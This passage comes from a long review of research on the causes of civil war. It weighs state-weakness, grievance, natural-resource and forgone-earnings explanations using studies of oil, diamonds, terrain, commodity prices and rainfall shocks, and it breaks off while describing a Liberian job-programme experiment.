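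The proxies for grievance were much worse predictors of civil war. More diverse countries had more civil wars, but the association disappeared when Fearon and Laitin controlled for income. In a simpler analysis of income and ethnic make-up alone, a fairly rich and ethnically diverse country had about a 5% chance of war within five years, while a fairly poor and homogeneous one had about 15%. Countries with an ethnic majority facing a sizeable minority were no more at risk than others. Collier and Hoeffler had found that this kind of ethnic dominance raised the risk, but Collier and colleagues later failed to reproduce the result.

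Democracies had as many civil war onsets as other states with similar incomes, and better protection of civil liberties did not significantly lower the risk. State discrimination against minority religions made no systematic difference, and discrimination against regional languages was associated with slightly lower odds of war. Income inequality had no detectable effect. When Fearon and Laitin counted only wars that were at least partly ethnic, ethnic diversity still did not predict them. One of their measures of religious diversity did, but the other gave weak results.

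Controlling for income could hide an effect of diversity or discrimination. For example, if discrimination keeps a country poor, comparing countries with equal incomes leaves out any effect discrimination has on war through poverty. Fearon and Laitin accepted that ethnic diversity might cause war indirectly by lowering income or weakening the state. They argued that even then, the violence would occur because a weak government could not stop insurgents. This is a reasonable account of how wars start, but it leaves open whether diversity or discrimination is one of the underlying causes.

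Fearon and Laitin's model also predicts individual wars poorly. They report in *Civil war narratives* (2005) that it gave Cyprus a less than 0.2% chance of war in 1974, the year war broke out there. Of the wars that occurred, it gave the highest probability to the South Moluccan revolt against Indonesia in 1950, at 45%, nearly twice the next highest.

They therefore began to study randomly chosen countries in detail, starting with Burkina Faso and Algeria. Burkina Faso is very poor, but it has a small population, no mountains and no oil exports, and it had no civil war in its first 40 years of independence. Its yearly risks under the model add up to 0.74 expected wars over that period, which implies a little under an even chance of no war at all. The country's peace is therefore consistent with the model but is only weak evidence for it.

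The same paper describes a common path to war, which it calls "sons of the soil". In Sri Lanka, the Chittagong Hills of Bangladesh and the Indonesian province of Aceh, leaders of the dominant ethnic group tried to relieve pressure on its land by opening up less developed regions to settlers. Rebels then took up arms in the name of the people who already lived there.

This looks like a war over a grievance, but Fearon and Laitin ruled out that explanation because national levels of grievance did not predict war in their regressions. They would accept a particular grievance as a cause only if it differed from others in a way that would predict war when coded for every country. This rule stops researchers from explaining each war by whatever its rebels complained about, but it also gives a lot of weight to national measures that do not record whether a government is settling outsiders on a particular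 group's land.

### What low income stands for

The theory depends on treating low income as a sign of a weak state, but Fearon and Laitin gave three reasons why poor countries might have more insurgencies:

- Richer governments can afford better administration, police and armed forces, so rebels face a stronger opponent.
- Richer countries have more roads and more government offices in the countryside, so rebels have fewer places to hide, even from the same number of soldiers.
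- People in poor countries have worse alternatives to life as a guerrilla, so rebels find recruits more easily. This is Collier and Hoeffler's argument about forgone earnings.

Income per head can stand for any of these, because police budgets, roads and wages all tend to rise together. A strong effect of income in a regression therefore cannot show which of them prevents war. Fearon and Laitin tried to isolate recruitment by adding the share of the population that is male and aged 15 to 24. Its coefficient was positive, as expected, but not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). Male secondary schooling, which Collier and Hoeffler had used, also predicted war less well than income did.

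Fearon and Laitin took these results as consistent with their view that income mainly reflects the strength of the state, but they said the evidence was not definitive. Poor countries also tend to have many young men, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two in a regression. Average income may also measure a young man's prospects better than schooling does, especially where there are few jobs for people who finish school. Income could then predict rebellion better than schooling even if the real cause were that young men with poor prospects are easier to recruit.

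Poorer countries have more wars, but this does not show that a country becomes safer as it grows richer. Median income roughly doubled between 1950 and 1999. According to the model, this should have cut the median country's odds of a civil war starting by about 35%, yet wars kept breaking out at about the same rate. Fearon and Laitin did not know why, but suggested that some countries had stayed poor while others grew, that small arms had become easier to get, or that knowledge of how to run an insurgency had spread.

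They also compared each country only with itself over time, which removes the influence of fixed characteristics such as geography. Income measured in dollars was then no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16), but the logarithm of income still was (p = 0.02). The logarithm measures proportional change, so $500 counts for more in a poor country than in a rich one. A later working paper, *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War*, finds that the worldwide effects of income and population disappear after controlling for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year, though both effects remain in sub-Saharan Africa. The evidence that poorer countries are more prone to civil war is therefore strong, but outside sub-Saharan Africa there is less evidence that growth itself prevents war.

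### The colonial empires after 1945

Fearon and Laitin also made a historical argument that does not rely on income. Their list includes 13 colonial wars, fought in the British, French, Belgian, Portuguese and Dutch empires. Before the Second World War, these empires had governed the same mountains and much the same mixture of peoples, from the same distances, with fairly little active rebellion. Colonial oppression did not suddenly increase after 1945, but the war had greatly weakened the imperial states, and the new United Nations system supported independence movements. Fearon and Laitin argue that this shift in power helps to explain why the revolts came when they did.

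The comparison is useful because many possible causes stayed roughly the same while the rulers' strength changed. It fits the theory better than it fits the claim that colonial subjects rebelled because their rulers had become more oppressive. The 13 wars also fit the statistical model fairly well. When Fearon and Laitin included them, the estimates for income, population, mountains and new states changed little, and ethnic diversity still had no statistically significant effect. States with territory separated from the capital by sea or by another country now had 2.2 times the odds of onset. This estimate largely reflects the experience of the empires, since all of them had such territory.

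Fearon and Laitin did not measure oppression in the colonies, and even if it was stable, discontent could have grown. On Gurr's definition, grievance can grow when people come to believe that they deserve more. A new international order that treated colonial rule as illegitimate could have raised expectations while weakening the rulers, and both changes would have encouraged revolt after 1945. The colonial case is therefore good evidence that weaker rulers face more rebellion, but it does not rule out growing discontent as part of the cause.

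### Measuring the strength of the state directly

The clearest way to test the theory is to replace income with a direct measure of state capacity, a government's ability to tax, administer and police its territory. Researchers have disagreed about how to measure it. Hendrix (2010), in *Measuring state capacity*, compared 15 existing measures and found that three underlying factors accounted for over 90% of the variation in them, with the main factor reflecting the quality of the bureaucracy. He recommended using both expert ratings of bureaucratic quality and a country's capacity to collect taxes. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, also identify three dimensions of state capacity, which they expect to reinforce one another. If they do, it will be hard to tell whether good policing or good administration prevents war.

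Tests with tax data have given mixed results. Researchers use these data because a government able to collect taxes across its territory can probably also keep watch over it. Fjelde and de Soysa (2009), in *Coercion, Co-optation, or Cooperation?*, are among those who have used this measure. Müller-Crepon, Hunziker and Cederman (2021) reviewed their study and others in *Roads to Rule, Roads to Rebel* and judged the relationship between tax collection and civil war inconclusive. They also found only mixed support at the national level for the claim that states with weak armies and little money have more wars.

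One difficulty is reverse causation. A government that fears revolt may tax its people lightly, so low taxes can be a result of that fear. War also destroys state capacity. *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable* similarly argues that the collapse of state authority is a poor explanation of why a civil war began, because the collapse usually follows from the war, as armed groups take territory from the government.

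Expert ratings have given the theory more support. *Governance and Civil War Onset* (Fearon 2011) attributed the higher risk of civil war in low-income countries to poor governance and weak institutions. A related article by Fearon, *Fragilité des États, indicateurs de gouvernance et risque de guerre civile*, used ratings such as the World Bank's governance indicators. Rich countries score well on all of these, so a link between good ratings and peace could largely reflect income. Fearon therefore looked at countries whose ratings were worse than their incomes would predict, and found that they had a higher risk of war in later years. This is evidence that the quality of government matters separately from wealth. However, the ratings are partly impressions, and experts may rate a country lower because they already expect conflict there.

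Müller-Crepon and colleagues argued that the risk of rebellion depends on how much control the state has over people compared with its possible challengers. They measured this for ethnic groups in Africa by using a machine-learning program to turn old Michelin road maps into a digital atlas, from which they calculated travel times. In their theory, a group is at greater risk if it is hard to reach from the capital but its members can easily reach one another.

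Data on conflict since 1997 support this. If a group is 10% harder to reach from the capital, or 10% better connected internally, its territory has about 1.8% more armed groups, about 1.4% more battles between them, and about 1.3% more battles between armed groups and the government. These effects are modest, but they concern a single feature of state control. Since governments may build roads because they expect a revolt, Müller-Crepon and colleagues repeated the test with simulated road networks designed to connect each country's population efficiently, and found similar results.

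This study is probably the best evidence here that limited government reach makes armed conflict more likely. However, it counts armed groups and battles in Africa, and many of the conflicts it covers are far smaller than the civil wars on Fearon and Laitin's list. It also revises their view that rebels do best in places without roads, since good local roads help rebel leaders organise and control their followers. Müller-Crepon and colleagues deliberately left motives out of their analysis and did not examine how opportunity and grievance might combine.

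### Whether the mountain result survives

Mountains are a useful test of the theory because war cannot change them, as it can income or tax revenue. In Fearon and Laitin's main regressions, the effect of mountains is statistically significant, but its size depends on which wars are counted. The estimate roughly doubled when they used the Correlates of War list, and among ethnic wars alone it fell to a level that chance could easily explain. In Collier and colleagues' 2009 regressions, the effect fell short of statistical significance.

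Tollefsen and Buhaug (2015), in *Insurgency and Inaccessibility*, noted that many studies find no robust link between a country's geography and its risk of war. Linke, Witmer and colleagues (2017), in *Mountainous Terrain and Civil Wars*, likewise wrote that there is limited evidence of a correlation between mountains and conflict.

National terrain figures are a crude test because a mountainous country can have its war on the plains, and a flat one can still offer good cover. The social scientist Blattman has described how tall grass in northern Uganda let rebels wait in ambush a few steps from a road, which a measure of mountains would miss. Shaver, Carter and Shawa (2019), in *Terrain ruggedness and land cover*, tried to improve on national figures with global data on ruggedness and vegetation at resolutions as fine as one kilometre.

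Studies of where fighting happens within countries have mostly found that remote places are more dangerous, but they disagree about rough terrain. Tollefsen and Buhaug found that rough terrain and other physical obstacles raised the local risk of conflict in Africa after the Cold War, as did the political and cultural exclusion of local groups. Both effects largely held when they tested them together. Cederman, Buhaug and Rød (2009), in *Ethno-Nationalist Dyads and Civil War*, compared ethnic groups and found that rough terrain and distance from the capital both raised the risk of territorial conflict. But *Local Determinants of African Civil Wars, 1970-2001*, which divides Africa into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres, reports that territorial conflict was more likely in thinly populated areas near borders and far from the capital, and in places without significant rough terrain.

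The size of the areas researchers compare may explain some of the disagreement. Linke and colleagues studied violence in five wars in the Caucasus. They expected that where the surrounding land was higher, insurgents would respond to government attacks more strongly than the government responded to theirs. They tested this with grid squares of several sizes and with administrative districts, and their conclusions changed with the unit. Their study covers fighting after a war has begun, so it provides little evidence about why wars start, but the same problem affects any study that divides a map into areas.

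The evidence for distance from the capital and poor access is therefore stronger than the evidence for mountains themselves. The meaning of the mountain result is also disputed. Carter, Shaver and Wright (2019), in *Places to hide*, argue that rugged land affects war partly by shaping which ethnic groups exist and how governments treat them. Over centuries, difficult terrain limited contact between communities and made repression harder, so more distinct groups survived in rugged areas. These groups now face a greater risk of political exclusion. Carter and colleagues estimate that this exclusion accounts for up to 40% of the effect of rugged terrain on civil war.

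The 40% is an upper estimate, and it assumes that nothing unmeasured causes both exclusion and war. At least 60% of the effect is left for other routes, such as the tactical advantage of places to hide. But the estimate undermines the use of mountains as a measure of feasibility alone, since part of their effect may come from a political grievance.

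## Oil, diamonds and other resources

Natural resources are as hard to classify as mountains, because the same oilfield can pay for a rebellion and give people a reason to start one. Resources could cause civil war in at least four ways:

- Rebels can steal them, or extort money from those who produce them.
- Resource revenue makes it more rewarding to capture the state, or to break away with the region that holds the deposits.
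- A government that lives off oil has less need to tax its people, so it may never build the local administration that would help it find rebels.
- Extraction can anger people nearby, who may lose land, live with pollution or see the money go to the capital.

Finance and state weakness are forms of opportunity, and local anger is a grievance. The larger prize that resources offer could be a motive or an opportunity. Ross (2006), in *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War*, counts it as a motive because it gives rebels more to fight for. But if greed is equally common everywhere, as Collier and Hoeffler assume, a larger prize is a better opportunity.

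Offshore oil helps to distinguish these explanations. It brings in government revenue just as onshore oil does, but rebels can rarely extort money from a rig at sea, separatists are less likely to claim the oil, and drilling for it takes no farmland. If oil causes war by weakening the state or by making control of the government more valuable, offshore oil should raise the risk of war as much as onshore oil does.

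### The commodity-export curve

Collier and Hoeffler measured resources by a country's primary commodity exports as a share of GDP. In their 2004 baseline model, an otherwise average country with no such exports has about a 1% risk of a civil war starting within five years. The risk peaks at about 22% when these exports are 33% of GDP.

The curve comes from entering the export share into the regression twice, once as it is and once squared. If *s* is the share, commodity exports add

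18.9*s* − 29.4*s*²

to the logarithm of the odds of war. At the average share of 0.16 this comes to about 2.3. It peaks at about 3.0 when *s* is 0.32 and is back near zero when *s* is 0.64, so a country that depends almost entirely on commodities has about the same estimated risk as one that exports none. A formula of this kind is symmetrical, so the steep rise at low shares, where most countries are, helps to determine how steeply it falls at high ones.

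Commodity exports averaged 14.9% of GDP before wars and 16.9% in peaceful episodes, but peaceful countries tended to have either very low or very high shares. Even after Collier and Hoeffler removed Saudi Arabia and three other peaceful countries with very high shares, the risk of war still rose and then fell as the share increased.

They interpreted the result as evidence of extortion, but also considered that commodity dependence might lead to bad government and therefore to grievance. Against this second explanation, they noted that they had controlled for income, growth and political rights, but admitted that they could not control for corruption. They also found that changes in export prices during an episode had no effect on the risk of war. This counts against the extortion explanation, because higher prices give rebels more to extort, although they thought rebels might respond with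 a delay.

Fearon (2005), in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, reproduced the result with Collier and Hoeffler's own data and then changed one feature of the analysis at a time. He first replaced the five-year episodes with country-years, which reduced missing data and raised the number of wars in the regression from 52 to 69. Commodity exports no longer improved the model significantly at the 5% level (p = 0.08). When he dropped control variables that had little relation to war, the p-value rose to between 0.15 and 0.21.

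He then kept the five-year episodes but filled in the missing data statistically. In the original analysis, the risk rose from 1.1% for a country at the 10th percentile of commodity exports to 11% for one at the 90th. With the missing data filled in, it rose only from 2.3% to 7.4%.

Fearon also estimated the shape of the relationship without assuming a formula. The risk of war rose until commodity exports reached 20% to 25% of GDP and then levelled off, with almost no sign of a fall. The rise appeared only in more populous countries. Among the most populous third of observations, wars started in 18% of episodes with high commodity exports and 6% of those with low exports. Among the least populous third, the figures were 3% and 4%.

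He also objected that the measure leaves out diamonds and illegal drugs, two of the best-known sources of rebel money, and consists mainly of cash crops and oil. Making large profits from these requires control of a national production or distribution system, which rebels seldom have. In an earlier study of 13 wars in which resources were especially likely to have played a part, Ross found none in which rebels paid their start-up costs by looting oil or legal crops.

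Fearon still thought that easier funding probably makes civil war more likely. His results do not rule out an effect of commodity exports, but they show that the estimated effect depends heavily on choices that should matter little. The rise-and-fall curve is therefore weak evidence that rebels start wars where there is most to loot.

### Oil and the start of wars

The evidence on oil is stronger. Fearon and Laitin classed a country as an oil exporter if fossil fuels brought in at least a third of its export revenue. They estimated that an otherwise median country had a 10% risk of civil war over ten years, compared with 21% if it was an oil exporter. Adding a variable for the Middle East and North Africa barely changed the result, so it did not come from that region alone. The size of the estimate depended on the list of wars used. The odds ratio was about 2.1 in their main analysis, 1.7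 when they included colonial wars and 3.6 with the Correlates of War list.

Fearon and Laitin attributed the link between oil and civil war mainly to weak states. Fearon tested this explanation with investors' ratings of how reliably 115 governments honoured contracts, and found that oil exporters scored worse than other countries with the same income. Ross doubted that the ratings measured state weakness, because an oil company cannot move its wells once it has paid for them, which gives even a strong government a reason to break the contract.

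Ross also criticised dividing resource exports by GDP. Factory owners can leave when they expect a war but mines cannot be moved, so a coming war can raise this ratio before the fighting starts. To avoid this reverse causation, he used fuel rents per person, which are the value of the oil, gas and coal a country produces minus extraction costs, divided by its population.

Between 1960 and 2000, an otherwise average country with no fuel rents had a 0.92% risk of civil war onset each year. With rents of $100 per person the risk was 0.99%, and with $1,000 it was 1.8%. These figures hold income constant, but oil often makes a country richer. If rents of $1,000 also raised income by $1,000 per person, the risk would be 1.32%, and if they raised it by $2,150, the added risk would disappear. The risk from oil therefore depends partly on what a government does with the money.

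Onshore fuel predicted civil war under all nine definitions of war that Ross tried. But the estimates rest on few cases, and the result was no longer statistically significant when he removed two wars in Iran, in 1978 and 1979.

Ross found that offshore fuel predicted wars for control of the central government but not separatist wars. The first result fits the prize and weak-state explanations. However, 46 countries produced fuel both onshore and offshore, and no data showed how much came from each. Ross had to count all of their production in both categories, which blurs the comparison. Lujala (2010), in *The Spoils of Nature*, found that onshore production raised the risk of onset and offshore production did not. She also found that conflicts lasted about twice as long when the conflict zone contained oil, gas or gemstone deposits. Her results favour explanations that depend on access to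 the deposits, such as extortion, secession and local anger.

Ross also tested the prize explanation by asking whether rebels who want the state's money are drawn to governments with large budgets or other non-tax income. Neither predicted war. He found better support for the idea that resources encourage secession. In at least 13 of the 22 separatist wars that began in fuel-producing countries between 1960 and 1999, the region that wanted to leave produced some of the fuel. But the amounts were often tiny, and only six of the 22 wars began in countries with fuel rents above $100 per person.

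Oil producers differ from other countries in ways that even a good measure of oil does not account for. When Cotet and Tsui (2013), in *Oil and Conflict*, compared each country only with itself over time, the association between oil reserves and civil war onset disappeared. They also used luck in oil exploration to test whether discoveries cause political violence and found little robust evidence that they do. Lei and Michaels (2014), in *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?*, estimated that very large discoveries raised the incidence of armed conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points, with the strongest effect in countries that had recently had armed conflicts or coups. Oil probably raises the risk of war in some countries, but the evidence that it generally doubles the risk comes from comparisons between countries that differ in many other ways.

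### Diamonds and contraband

Diamonds should provide a clearer test of the rebel finance explanation. Companies and governments usually control the deep mines that produce "primary" diamonds, while small teams with simple tools can dig "secondary" diamonds from near the surface. If diamonds start wars by funding rebels, secondary diamonds should raise the risk of war more.

Ross reports that Lujala and colleagues found more ethnic wars in countries with secondary diamonds and fewer in countries with primary ones. Ross measured the value of diamond production per person and found nearly the opposite. Primary diamonds predicted war under eight of his nine definitions, and secondary diamonds predicted only separatist wars.

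Both results are weak evidence because they rest on few wars. Of the 90 civil wars that began between 1960 and 1999 on the list Ross used, only 12 were in countries that produced more than trivial amounts of diamonds, and only seven of those 12 were in countries that produced primary diamonds. Four of the seven were in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the result disappears without that country. Two more were Russia's wars in Chechnya, thousands of kilometres from its Siberian diamond mines.

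Contraband, here meaning gemstones, timber and drugs, seems to matter more for keeping a war going than for starting one. It helped to fund 7 of the 92 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1988, and 8 of the 36 that began later. Rebels in Angola and Cambodia, who were already at war, turned to gemstones around 1990 because the end of the Cold War had cut off their foreign funding. Ross confirmed that wars with contraband funding last longer but doubted that the funding had been shown to be the cause. Long wars could also lead to contraband funding, because they give rebels more time to find something to sell.

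### When world prices change

World prices help researchers avoid some of these problems. A village cannot change the world price of oil, so if violence rises in oil-producing places when the price goes up, the violence did not cause the price change. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, applied this idea to more than 900 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005. Colombia exports enough coffee to influence its price, so for coffee they used price changes caused by the export volumes of other large producers.

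Coffee and oil prices had opposite effects on violence in Colombia. When coffee prices fell sharply after 1997, violence rose more where more coffee was grown. Dube and Vargas estimated that the fall increased guerrilla attacks by about 18% more, and attacks by paramilitaries (armed groups that fought the guerrillas) by about 31% more, in the average coffee municipality than in places without coffee. Coffee needs many workers, so a fall in its price lowers wages, and people then give up less by joining an armed group. Oil needs few workers but produces revenue that armed groups can seize. When its price rose, paramilitary attacks increased by about 14% more in the average oil-producing municipality than elsewhere.

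In *This Mine Is Mine!* (2017), Berman, Couttenier and colleagues studied 14 minerals across Africa. They divided the continent into squares of half a degree, about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and tracked conflict in each from 1997 to 2010. Violence increased in mining areas when the world price of their minerals rose. They estimated that the long rise in mineral prices could explain up to a quarter of the average level of violence in African countries over the period. They also found that armed groups that gained control of a mining area then fought more elsewhere. This is hard to explain by anger around the mine, but would be expected if the mine was funding the war.

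Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined 46 studies of how commodity prices affect conflict. Price changes had no effect on average, but higher prices for labour-intensive crops reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can mine by hand increased it. This may explain why Collier and Hoeffler found no effect of export prices, since their measure combined coffee and oil.

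These studies show cause and effect better than the cross-country regressions do. But they mostly measure the amount of violence in particular places, and Colombia was at war throughout the years Dube and Vargas studied. The studies show that money and wages affect the amount of fighting, which is not quite the same as showing why a war began.

### Local grievance and the war in Aceh

Anger over extraction is common, but it does not usually lead to rebellion. In *Concession Stands*, Christensen (2019) found that protests or riots became roughly twice as likely in African localities after commercial mining began, while rebel activity did not increase. He found little evidence that environmental damage or inequality explained the protests. He suggested instead that communities do not know how much a mine earns and may protest when they suspect the company is offering them too little.

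In the Indonesian province of Aceh, a complaint about resources became part of an armed rebellion. Prospectors found a large gas field there in 1971. Hasan di Tiro, a businessman who had lost a bid for a pipeline contract at the new gas plant, founded the Free Aceh Movement in 1976, before the plant had exported any gas. The movement accused the government in Jakarta of taking Aceh's wealth and promised that independence would make the province rich. It had few fighters, and the army crushed it within a few years.

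The gas therefore caused grievance before it could have funded the rebels. The movement returned in 1989 with fighters who had trained in Libya, and the army responded with a brutal campaign that gave many more Acehnese a reason to support the rebels. After President Suharto fell in 1998 and the government weakened, the movement expanded quickly. It collected "taxes" from villagers, businesses and contractors, and attacks around the gas fields led ExxonMobil to stop production for several months in 2001. By this stage finance and grievance supported each other, because the rebels could present extortion as a tax on wealth that belonged to Aceh.

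A national measure of resources reflects little of this. Fearon and Laitin date the start of the war to 1991. Ross puts Indonesia's fuel rents that year at $77 per person, below his threshold for a petroleum-rich country. The gas mattered because it was concentrated in one province.

But resource wealth and unfair revenue sharing were not enough to cause a rebellion. Aspinall (2007), in *The Construction of Grievance*, pointed out that the Indonesian provinces of Riau and East Kalimantan also had large oil or gas industries and similar complaints about Jakarta, yet neither had a violent separatist movement. He argued that the Acehnese already had a strong sense of themselves as a separate people whom Jakarta had wronged, and that this turned a dispute over revenue into a case for independence. Fearon and Laitin trace the war in Aceh partly to settlers from elsewhere in Indonesia.

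In the 2005 peace agreement, the Indonesian government let Aceh keep 70% of the revenue from its oil and gas, and the Free Aceh Movement gave up its demand for independence and agreed to demobilise 3,000 fighters. The concession on revenue addressed one of the rebels' oldest complaints, but it came after a long army offensive had weakened them and the tsunami of December 2004 had devastated the province.

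## Poverty and the earnings a rebel gives up

A rebel leader with money from oil or diamonds still needs fighters, who should be easier to find where people are poor. Low income is the most dependable statistical predictor of civil war onset, but it is hard to interpret because poor countries may have recruits who give up little pay to fight, a weak state or economic grievances.

Low income may not cause rebellion. Investors and traders pull back when they expect a war, so income can fall before the fighting starts, and a corrupt government can separately cause both poverty and war. To test whether low income leads to rebellion, researchers therefore need changes in income that neither politics nor a coming war could have caused.

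### Wages and prizes

In the forgone-earnings argument, joining a rebel group is a choice between jobs. Suppose a farm labourer earns $300 a year and a rebel group offers him food, pay and loot worth $400. If he wants at least $200 more than his farm income to make up for the danger, he stays on the farm. When a drought cuts that income to $150, he accepts the same offer, although his opinion of the government has not changed.

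The main objection is that a richer economy is also a richer prize. Let *V* be the value of what the rebels would control if they won, *q* their chance of winning, *n* the number of rebels who would share the prize, and *w* the income each gives up. Leaving danger aside, fighting pays if

*qV* / *n* > *w*

If the whole economy doubles in size, the prize *V* and the wage *w* both double. The level of income should therefore make no difference, because only the wage relative to the prize matters. Collier and Hoeffler's 2000 model avoided this problem by assuming that the tribute rebels could extract grows more slowly than wages. The opposite effects of coffee and oil prices in Colombia also fit the inequality, since coffee prices mostly change *w* and oil prices mostly change *V*.

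A temporary loss of income distinguishes the effect of forgone earnings from the effect of the prize better than a permanent loss does. A failed harvest lowers what people can earn this year but hardly changes the value of controlling the state for the next 20 years. If forgone earnings matter, bad years should bring more rebellion, even if the value of controlling the state also matters.

### Rain as a source of bad years

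In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) used rainfall to find years when growth slowed for reasons other than war in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. In the median African country only 1% of cropland was irrigated, so a dry year tended to bring a poor harvest and slower growth. Earlier researchers had guarded against reverse causation by using income from before the war, but Miguel and colleagues objected that this works only if nobody expected the war.

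Their method first estimates how much economic growth changes with rainfall, then whether conflict is more common when rainfall predicts slow growth. This excludes changes in growth that are unrelated to rain, including those caused by a coming war's effect on investment. The method assumes that rain affects conflict only through the economy. If heavy rain also washed out roads that the army needed, the second step would wrongly attribute the effect on conflict to growth.

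When rainfall was 20% higher than the year before, economic growth was about one percentage point higher that year and about half a point higher the next. As a check, Miguel and colleagues also tested the following year's rainfall, which cannot affect this year's harvest, and its estimated effect was close to zero.

In the second step, a five-point drop in growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points. That is nearly half the usual risk, since conflict was under way in 27% of the country-years. Conflict here means at least 25 battle deaths in a year. The main estimates include every year of fighting, so they don't distinguish bad harvests that start wars from those that prolong them.

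The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 24 percentage points for a five-point drop in growth. Even that interval may be too narrow, because rainfall predicts growth only weakly. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of that prediction, was 4.5, below the common rule of thumb of at least 10. When Miguel and colleagues related conflict to growth directly, without using rainfall, they found almost no association. They suspected that errors in African income statistics had obscured the association, but acknowledged that such errors might instead have made the rainfall estimate too large.

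### Ciccone's objection

In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on the earlier article, Ciccone (2011) argued that Miguel and colleagues had misread the rainfall data. They had measured the change in rainfall from one year to the next, but rainfall tends to return to its average. Rainfall therefore falls sharply in a normal year that follows a very wet one, even though no crops have failed.

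He showed algebraically how this could mislead. Suppose the chance of conflict depends on the logarithm of rainfall this year, last year and the year before, with weights *a*₀, *a*₁ and *a*₂. Positive weights mean that rain makes conflict more likely and drought makes it less likely. If rainfall is independent from year to year and a researcher uses only the yearly changes in it, the estimated effect of last year's change will be

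(*a*₀ + *a*₁ − 2*a*₂) / 3

If *a*₀ and *a*₁ are 1 and *a*₂ is 2, the result is −2/3. The researcher would take the minus sign to mean that falling rainfall leads to conflict, even though in this example a drought lowers the risk in all three years.

Ciccone found that the original result came from a higher risk of conflict two years after heavy rain. Low rainfall in the previous year did not significantly raise the risk, though it should have if poor harvests drove men to fight. When he extended the data to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict. In *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, he argued that temporary losses of income lower the risk.

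Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that Ciccone had tested the effect of rain, not of growth. When they repeated the two-step analysis using the amount of rainfall instead of the change in it, a five-point drop in growth raised the chance of conflict by 9.5 percentage points (p = 0.053), down from nearly 13. The result still supported the original conclusion, though less strongly, and the first step, in which rainfall predicts growth, was even weaker than before (F-statistic of 3.3).

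They also pointed out that rainfall one year earlier had an estimated effect of −0.115 and rainfall two years earlier an effect of +0.110. If the change in rainfall is what matters, the two effects should be nearly equal and opposite, as these are. But both standard errors are close to 0.08, so the data could hardly have ruled out this pattern or many others.

Miguel and Satyanath found that rainfall stopped predicting African economic growth after 1999, perhaps because other parts of the economy had grown faster than farming. Rainfall since then cannot be used to estimate how a loss of income affects conflict, so Ciccone's null result for the longer period is not strong evidence against their claim. They also acknowledged that such findings are fragile. New releases of the conflict and rainfall data had correlations of only about 0.85 and 0.89 with the versions used in 2004, and they thought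 such revisions mattered more than the choice between rainfall levels and changes.

They defended using changes by citing research in behavioural economics which finds that people react strongly to losses compared with what they are used to. This is awkward for the forgone-earnings argument, because a labourer who simply compares this year's wage with a rebel's pay should not care what he earned last year. A reaction to the loss itself is closer to Gurr's relative deprivation.

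### Export prices and new wars

Researchers can also study income changes caused by world prices, as they did with oil and minerals. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found that export price shocks had no effect on the start of new conflicts, even when the shocks were large and the countries were at high risk. The shocks did change the growth of national income, so they were not simply too small to matter.

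Rising export prices were associated with slightly shorter and less deadly wars. The prize argument predicts the opposite, since higher export prices usually bring the state more revenue and should make capturing the state more attractive. Bazzi and Blattman suggested that governments with more revenue fight insurgents better and that individuals have less reason to keep fighting when incomes rise.

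In the 2011 working-paper version of *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman argued that starting a war is harder than escalating one, so a fall in wages might add fighters to an existing rebellion but not be enough to start a new one. Some earlier studies had linked higher prices to more war and others to less, and Bazzi and Blattman showed that these findings depended on how conflict was measured and which countries were included. They also worried that studies finding no effect often go unpublished.

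Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalysed Bazzi and Blattman's data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, and traced the null result to how they built their price index. The index for each country is an average of world commodity prices, weighted by how much of each commodity the country exports. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weights over time, using exports from two to four years earlier, so the index can move when world prices do not. If unrest stops the coffee harvest, for example, cotton gets a larger weight and the index shifts. Using earlier exports may not solve this, because political trouble can disrupt trade years before a war.

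Ciccone kept the weights fixed, looked only at farm products, and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in their prices over three years lowered the yearly risk of civil war onset by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, about 30% of the usual risk. The effect was larger in sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, at about 1.6 points against a usual risk of 2.6%. These results concern only the start of major wars, those with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year, which the rainfall study's main estimates did not isolate.

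This is the best recent evidence that farm incomes affect civil war onset, but it is not overwhelming. The p-values for the full sample are about 0.03, and several of those for Africa lie between 0.05 and 0.08. When Ciccone used only the price of each country's main farm export, the estimate for the full period was not statistically significant. The estimate with updated weights also implied fewer wars, though the effect was about a third as large, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest.

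### Growers and buyers of food

Even if higher farm prices reliably reduced war, the reason could be higher wages or a stronger state, since governments often tax exports. McGuirk and Burke (2017), in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, a working paper they revised in 2020, separated these explanations by comparing places within countries. When world food prices rose, fighting over territory fell in areas that grew food and increased in areas that did not, where people have to buy it. A stronger government should have reduced the fighting in both. The difference suggests that household incomes matter, because higher food prices make farmers richer and people who buy food poorer.

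McGuirk and Burke also found that higher food prices increased a different kind of violence, which they call output conflict, in which people try to take crops and other produce by force. IGC's *Food fights*, a short summary of the research, reports that this happened in both rural and urban areas. So the prize argument is right about theft, while the forgone-earnings argument better explains battles for territory, which are closer to civil war. However, a price rise is also a grievance for people who buy food, and the pattern cannot show whether they fought because they had less to lose or because they were angry.

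### Farm work for former fighters

Governments, armies and aid agencies run job programmes for young men and former combatants on the theory that a man with decent work will not take up arms. *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan 2016) reports a randomised experiment on one such programme in Liberia, among former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. The programme offered some of them farm training, counselling and capital in the form of farm inputs.

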